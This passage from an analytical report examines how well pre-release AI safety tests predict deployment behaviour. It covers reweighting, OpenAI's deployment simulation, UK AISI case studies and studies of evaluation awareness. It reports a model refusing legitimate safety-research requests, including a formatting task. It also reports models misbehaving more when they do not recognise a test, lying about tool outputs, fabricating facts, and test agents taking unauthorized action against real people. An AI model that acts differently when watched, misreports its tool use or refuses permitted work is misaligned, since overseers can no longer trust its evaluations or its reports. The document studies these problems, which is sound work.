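or about 0.18%. The headline figure from the tests is more than eleven times too high, although every test was accurate.

Reweighting also shows that more tests would help in routine contexts, which are so common that they account for over half of the misbehaviour in deployment (0.098 of the 0.178 points). Yet 1,000 routine tests would turn up only about one case, which gives a 95% interval for the routine rate of about 0.003% to 0.56%. Even if the 4% were known exactly, the deployment rate could then be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.62%. A suite of mostly difficult cases is good for finding failures, but it can leave the overall rate very uncertain.

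Now suppose that 1% of deployment contexts are of a kind that nobody tested, and that the other 99% have the same mix as before. The agent might misbehave in none of the untested contexts or in all of them, so the deployment rate lies between

0.99 × 0.178% ≈ 0.18%

and

0.99 × 0.178% + 1% ≈ 1.18%

The range is as wide as the untested share. It would be twice as wide for a treatment effect, which, unlike a rate, can be negative. If the developers could justify assuming that the misbehaviour rate in the untested contexts is at most 10%, the upper limit would fall to about 0.28%.

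### When the agent recognizes every test

Reweighting fails completely if the agent recognizes every test and never mistakes deployment for one. The analyst needs to know how the agent behaves in contexts where it doesn't suspect a test, but the tests include no such contexts. The weight for each one would be its share of deployment divided by its share of the tests, which is zero. Without a further assumption, the test results are compatible with any rate of the behavior in deployment, from 0% to 100%. Reweighting fails for the same reason with the nurses' phone calls in a medical trial.

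The extra assumption that would restore the estimate is

P(y | do(x), c, recognized) = P(y | do(x), c, not recognized)

On the diagram, this means deleting the arrow from recognition to conduct. A weaker assumption would give a range. If recognizing a test never makes misbehaviour more common, and misbehaviour is at most three times as common when the agent doesn't recognize a test as when it does, the deployment rate in the example is between 0.18% and 0.53%. The factor of three has to come from a source other than these tests.

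One way to get evidence is to present the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define the difference in behavior between the two forms as the quantity to report, and prove that a single score averaged over both cannot reveal it. For example, one model might behave well in every test-like context and badly in every ordinary one, while another behaves well half the time in both. If each form appears equally often, the two models get the same average score.

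A difference between the test setting and deployment can make a safety claim false. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, an agent schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim that the rate in deployment will be below 10%. If the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25%.

Recognizing a test can change a model's conduct. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, covert misbehaviour became more common. But recognition doesn't always have this effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the different aspects of test awareness were only weakly related in open language models, with one of 15 correlations statistically significant. Measuring how often a model recognizes tests is therefore no substitute for measuring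 whether its conduct changes.

An analyst might instead keep only the tests that the agent didn't recognize. That could introduce a new bias, because recognition is a collider. The selection node affects it, and unrecorded features of the context may affect both recognition and conduct. If agents recognize elaborate tests more easily than simple ones, the remaining tests will be unusually simple and may offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.

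How an agent recognizes a test also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition due to the task from recognition due to the environment. To separate the two, researchers collected records of the institute's staff using a coding agent for real work. More realistic files and tools can remove clues in the environment, but some tasks are suspicious in themselves, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work. Recognition due to the task may weaken the inference less. An agent that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to run a power station would also suspect one in a real power station, so recognition would not differ between the settings. That would change once such work became routine.

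### Why long tasks are harder

So far each context has been a single situation. In a long task, the agent's early actions help determine its later contexts. With two steps, where a₁ is the first action, the transport formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(c₁) P(a₁ | do(x), c₁) P*(c₂ | c₁, a₁) P(y | do(x), c₁, a₁, c₂)

with the sum running over both contexts and the first action. Tests can supply the second and fourth factors, which describe the agent. Records of earlier use can supply the first. The third is how the deployment environment responds to each action, including actions that no earlier agent took, so a test environment has to imitate those responses correctly.

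A small difference in this factor can matter a lot. For example, two agents might both misbehave in 0.1% of steps when their tools work and 4% when a tool is failing. In a 50-step task, a working tool has a 2% chance of failing at each step. The first agent always repairs the tool before the next step, while the second never does.

| | Share of steps with a failing tool | Misbehaviour per 50-step task |
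|---|---|---|
| Repairs the tool | 2% | 0.09 cases |
| Leaves it broken | 38% | 0.78 cases |

Single-step tests would give both agents the same misbehaviour rate in each context. Reweighting those rates by the first agent's records would then understate the second agent's misbehaviour by a factor of almost nine.

Old records also become less useful as tasks get longer. If a new agent would choose the same action as its predecessor 90% of the time at each step, it would have followed the same path in only about 12% of 20-step records and 0.5% of 50-step records. Frauen and colleagues list this kind of limited overlap among the open problems in evaluating agents. Williams and colleagues mostly avoid it by replaying a real conversation up to some point and generating only the next response. This method may miss changes in the state of the tools and users' reactions to the new model.

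Logs of every step can at least show where a test and deployment differ. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail record omits this information. Two agents may pass the same bug-fixing test, one by understanding the bug and the other by copying the fix from the project's history. Copying won't work on a customer's new bug, because the history won't contain a fix. In their study of a customer-service test for a fictional airline, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an almost 50% underestimate of how consistently agents succeeded.

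### When people review the agent's work

Oversight adds another step to the prediction. A law firm may know how often an agent's drafts contain a defect and how often its lawyers miss one, and multiply the two rates to predict how often the finished work will be defective. Reynolds shows that this prediction can fail even if both rates are correct and come from the same systems and requests, because multiplying them leaves out an effect modifier.

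Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts, and the lawyers catch 90% of all the defective ones. The weaker system produces 40 defective drafts, all with invented citations, and the lawyers catch every one. The stronger system produces 10, all of which omit an important case, and the lawyers catch 5. Using the average catch rate, the firm would expect one defective draft from the stronger system to get through, but five do. The firm could have avoided the error by recording the type of defect in both studies.

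Reynolds proposes comparing five features wherever one study's conclusion becomes another's premise: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. This check is useful mainly when different organizations produced the two studies and used the same phrase, such as "legal tasks", to mean different things. It doesn't replace a selection diagram, and Reynolds defers to causal theory where the claim is causal.

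### Rates, comparisons and abilities

A claim about a rate requires the six assumptions. A comparison between two agents can still be right despite some errors that would make the rates themselves wrong. If recognizing a test halves both agents' misbehaviour in every context, the ratio of their rates is still correct, although the difference in percentage points is half what it should be. If only one of them recognizes tests, the comparison may be useless.

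A different mix of contexts can also reverse a ranking:

| | Routine contexts | Failing tools | Test suite (50/50) | Deployment (98/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1% | 4% | 2.05% | 0.18% |
| Agent B | 0.2% | 2% | 1.10% | 0.24% |

Agent B looks better in the tests but would misbehave more often in deployment. A buyer can choose between them without knowing exactly how often tools fail, because A has the lower rate of misbehavior whenever tools fail in less than about 4.8% of contexts. Rankings of real agents also change between tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means that two benchmarks give the same order.

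Deployment records don't automatically settle such comparisons. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a service that sends harder questions to a larger model. The larger model may then have the worse record even if it would do better than the smaller one on every question.

A claim about what an agent can do needs much less. One success shows that the agent could do the task under those conditions. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, so the same run showed that it can fabricate information. A single run is weak evidence of how often either would happen, and Kapoor and colleagues say that a few such runs aren't enough to rank agents, because results may vary more between runs than between agents.

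An agent's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the agent may have run out of time, been stopped by a CAPTCHA or deliberately done badly. A claim that an agent cannot do something in deployment therefore has to assume that nobody will give it better tools, a larger budget or more attempts.

Even a misbehaviour rate of 0.178% gives an 83% chance of at least one incident in 1,000 deployment contexts, if incidents are independent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) develops a way to predict how such risks grow with the number of queries, but doesn't study what happens if deployment queries differ in kind from the test queries.

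### Is there a deployment distribution to match?

Several researchers want to bring causal theory into AI evaluation. Frauen and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether their data can determine an answer before trying to estimate it. If the only judge favours long responses and nobody has unbiased human labels, collecting more judgments will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. They also suggest bounding the chance of harmful actions in unseen deployment conditions by considering every objective compatible with a model's observed behaviour.

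In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to research on models' internal workings. For example, researchers may find that changing certain internal activations makes a model refuse harmful requests. This shows the change's effect on the prompts they tried, but not that it would work against a new method of tricking the model. Both papers propose a research programme, and neither demonstrates that these methods predict behaviour in deployment better.

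A more basic doubt is whether there is a true P*(c), the deployment mix, to estimate. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no true distribution generates data about people, and that any distribution depends on which population and period the analyst chooses. They trained models to predict Americans' incomes, using either the latest year of data or the latest four. About 10% of the predictions for the following year differed by at least 10% between the two.

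Their alternative starts from a finite population, a fixed list of cases. Most large enough samples from that list will have an error rate close to the rate in the rest of the list. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also accepts random sampling from a population, which is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution.

The transport formula works just as well on this view. P*(c) can be the share of each context among all of an agent's sessions next March. Nobody can draw a random sample of those sessions in advance, so a developer has to assume that recent sessions resemble future ones. The developer also has to decide whose sessions to count.

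Developers can publish a rate for each kind of context instead of committing to one mix. In the main example, if s is the share of contexts with failing tools, the deployment rate is 0.1% + 3.9% × s. A company whose tools fail 1% of the time would expect a rate of 0.14%, and one whose tools fail 5% of the time would expect 0.30%. The single figure of 2.05% would be of little use to either company. Where uses vary, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several plausible versions of deployment. If nobody can construct a defensible version, they would leave the deployment claim undetermined.

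A company can also measure the agent on a sample of its own work instead of relying on the developer's tests. Reynolds calls this replacement, and it often gives better evidence. But Khosrowi's circle applies here too, because the company no longer needs to transport the developer's result.

Both approaches may be unavailable for the most dangerous behaviour. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and an agent's ability to copy itself to other computers. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and none achieved what the reviewers considered high external validity. The reviewers add that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm it was meant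 to prevent. Bounds on the overall failure rate help little here, because they don't reflect how much damage a single failure could do. If contexts too dangerous to test make up one in a million, leaving them untested widens the bounds by only 0.0001 percentage points.

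## How closely have pre-release tests of AI models matched their deployment?

To check whether a test predicted deployment, researchers have to measure the same behaviour before and after release. Few people can measure it after release, because developers hold the records of how customers use their models. The fullest comparison so far comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave and then counted how often they did.

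### Replaying old conversations

They call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
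5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The contexts come directly from real use, so the results don't have to be reweighted. The forecast still assumes that people will bring similar conversations to the new model, and that the model will behave the same way in the replay as in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates of misbehaviour, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

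Because the same graders scored both sets of replies, a mistake they make equally often in both doesn't count against the forecast. The study therefore tests whether the graded rate carries over to deployment, and the true rate could differ from the graded one.

### Direction and size

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was to test the new model on challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already publishes results on these when it releases a model, but only for some categories of disallowed content. The second method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

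The simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the 13 disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12, while the challenging prompts got 7 right. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of those prompts, and the resulting ties counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

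Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
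| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

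Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that the old rates would not change. It came closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. By the published rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5 with either method, and the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the old rates correlate with the new ones about as well as the forecasts do, at roughly 0.87.

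The simulation did better where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the true rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 such categories. These categories matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. A developer can only see which forecasts differ a lot from the old rate. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from it by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of those eight were closer to the true rate than the old rate was. On this evidence, a forecast of a large change justifies further investigation but is a poor estimate of the new rate.

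The direction of a change is easier to predict partly because the researchers compared two simulated rates, and that comparison can be right even if the same error affects both. For example, the simulated rate of hateful content was too low for both GPT-5.2 (14 per 100,000 instead of 18) and GPT-5.4 (25 instead of 39), but the simulations correctly predicted that the rate would rise.

The researchers registered their tests in advance and then had to correct them. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation. Another error had made the challenging prompts a weaker comparison. After the corrections, the simulation's rates still beat those from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers no longer call that test confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

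### Different conversations or a poor copy?

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

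GPT-5.4 writes the replies throughout. The first ratio on the right compares two replays, so it reflects only the change in conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model in the same period, so it reflects only how closely the replay matches real use. If the change in conversations multiplied a forecast by 1.5 and the replay's poor match to real use halved it, the forecast would be 25% too low. A developer who saw only this combined error would underestimate both problems.

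The poor copy caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that serves customers, which they have since fixed. They could fix it because they controlled both settings. The psychologists whose results varied between laboratories could not do the same because their procedures already matched.

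The finding that conversations mattered less comes from successive versions of one chatbot, which people probably used in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence about a model with new capabilities. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Replaying only the most recent conversations might therefore reduce the error.

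The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is only weak evidence that the search would find rarer misbehaviour.

### Agents and simulated tools

Copying the conditions of real use is hardest for agents. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the task was first done. Running an unreleased model on live systems would avoid this problem but could do real harm, as testing already has. In July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents that the institute was testing for cyber skills with access to the open internet took sustained and unauthorized action against real people and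 organizations.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used an agent based on GPT-5.4. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model four aids:

- the record of the original session, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
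- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But the researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice differences.

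A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, especially if the misbehaviour is rare. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. Because the model and the tasks were the same, this tests how well the simulation reproduces deployment but not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but published no rates from GPT-5.5's deployment to compare with the forecasts.

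AISI, which is not a developer of the models, has done similar work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, researchers built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by studying the product's traffic, then used it to rerun tasks from their staff's sessions with the real product. When they asked models which of two sessions was the test, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also ran scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They had no rate of sabotage in deployment to compare this result with.

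In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it described as concerning. It also happened to refuse twice outside the tests, when AISI's researchers asked for help with their actual work. One of those requests was to format the text of the test scenarios. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals were not confined to the tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

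Outside researchers who lack access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

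These results are respectable for conversations two or three years old, but accuracy depends on the kind of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. A few extreme cases may account for much of that figure, because the paper also gives an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six. Still, WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the conversations in the paper's sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

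Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in those eight categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four developers by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat users. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both tests could be measuring general quality. They had no deployment records from the other developers, so they could not check either ranking against the deployment of those developers' models. The grader was an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models, although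 replacing it with another OpenAI model changed the ranking very little.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of 10 million. The chance that a million replayed conversations contain no such case is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about ten such failures daily.

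To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs a sample of about three divided by the failure rate, or 30 million conversations in this case. By the same rule, if a million conversations contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages.

The limit is stricter for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because the automated search has to detect a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, they could expect to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. They found none, but they could have missed anything rarer.

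They suggest that future versions deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct for this by reweighting. Suppose a catastrophic failure can happen only when a model has access to a payment system. If 1 conversation in 10,000 includes that access, and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million. Replaying 10,000 conversations with payment access would produce about ten failures, and the developer could multiply that failure rate by the share of conversations with payment access to estimate the overall rate. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and the old records have to contain enough of them, which is impossible if payment access is new.

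### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replaying real conversations also removes many of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing school assignments.

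In that experiment, GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, and those replies may themselves hint that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the research programme LASR Labs, with two authors from AISI. It found that real conversations looked more or less test-like to models depending partly on which model had written the replies. Conversations with Claude models looked the most genuine to every judging model. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judging model's own didn't remove the difference.

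A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not matter much in practice. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations before release, it reasoned explicitly that it was in a test in 2.7 replies per 100,000, compared with 2.2 per 100,000 after release. These rates count only the suspicions that the model wrote down.

Li and colleagues also found that models recognize tests less reliably than the figures of 99% and 100% suggest. They gave 12 models 746 sessions, some from tests and some from public records of real use. Given one session of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each developer's family did best.

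### Does it say so?

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question on its own, or may consider it without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked after a session, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of sessions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less suspicious.

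The first pair of numbers also depends on the method of measurement. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a different result from AISI's testing, in which Opus 4.6 recognized 80% of tests as tests, up from 72% for its predecessor.

Whether a model mentions being tested may depend more on the task than on the setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned it in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and traced the awareness it did find to how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. Similarly, models recognized the sabotage scenarios even in AISI's realistic coding environment, often because the stakes were unusually high. Replaying real conversations can't help with those scenarios, because few real conversations contain them.

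### Does it act on it?

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In one kind of experiment, researchers add remarks about being in a test to a model's written reasoning, or remove them, and compare what the model does next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews three such studies. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research study mentioned earlier, the remarks reduced covert misbehaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that they had little effect on several open models.

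The third result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model may still recognize a test when its reasoning no longer mentions one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a particular style of code more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no mention of a test. One model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the study shows that behavior can change in tests without the reasoning mentioning them, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

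Another kind of experiment changes a model's internal activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed activations associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. If the same activations are weaker in deployment, tests of that model would understate how much it misbehaves there.

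But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that nothing real is at stake. The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

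Researchers can also tell a model what situation it is in. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 35 open models complied with an average of 18.0% of a set of harmful requests. That fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Much of the change may therefore come from any reminder that the answer matters, rather than from models behaving well because they are being graded. Individual models varied far more than these averages. For instance, calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

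An analyst therefore can't take a correction measured on one model and apply it to another, or even to a different kind of test of the same model. It would help to detect each case in which a model recognizes a test without saying so, because analysts could then compare its behavior with and without that recognition. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can do this. They trained an open model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to check the results of three families of tools for reading a model's internal activations. None of the tools consistently did better than chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues to recognize tests.
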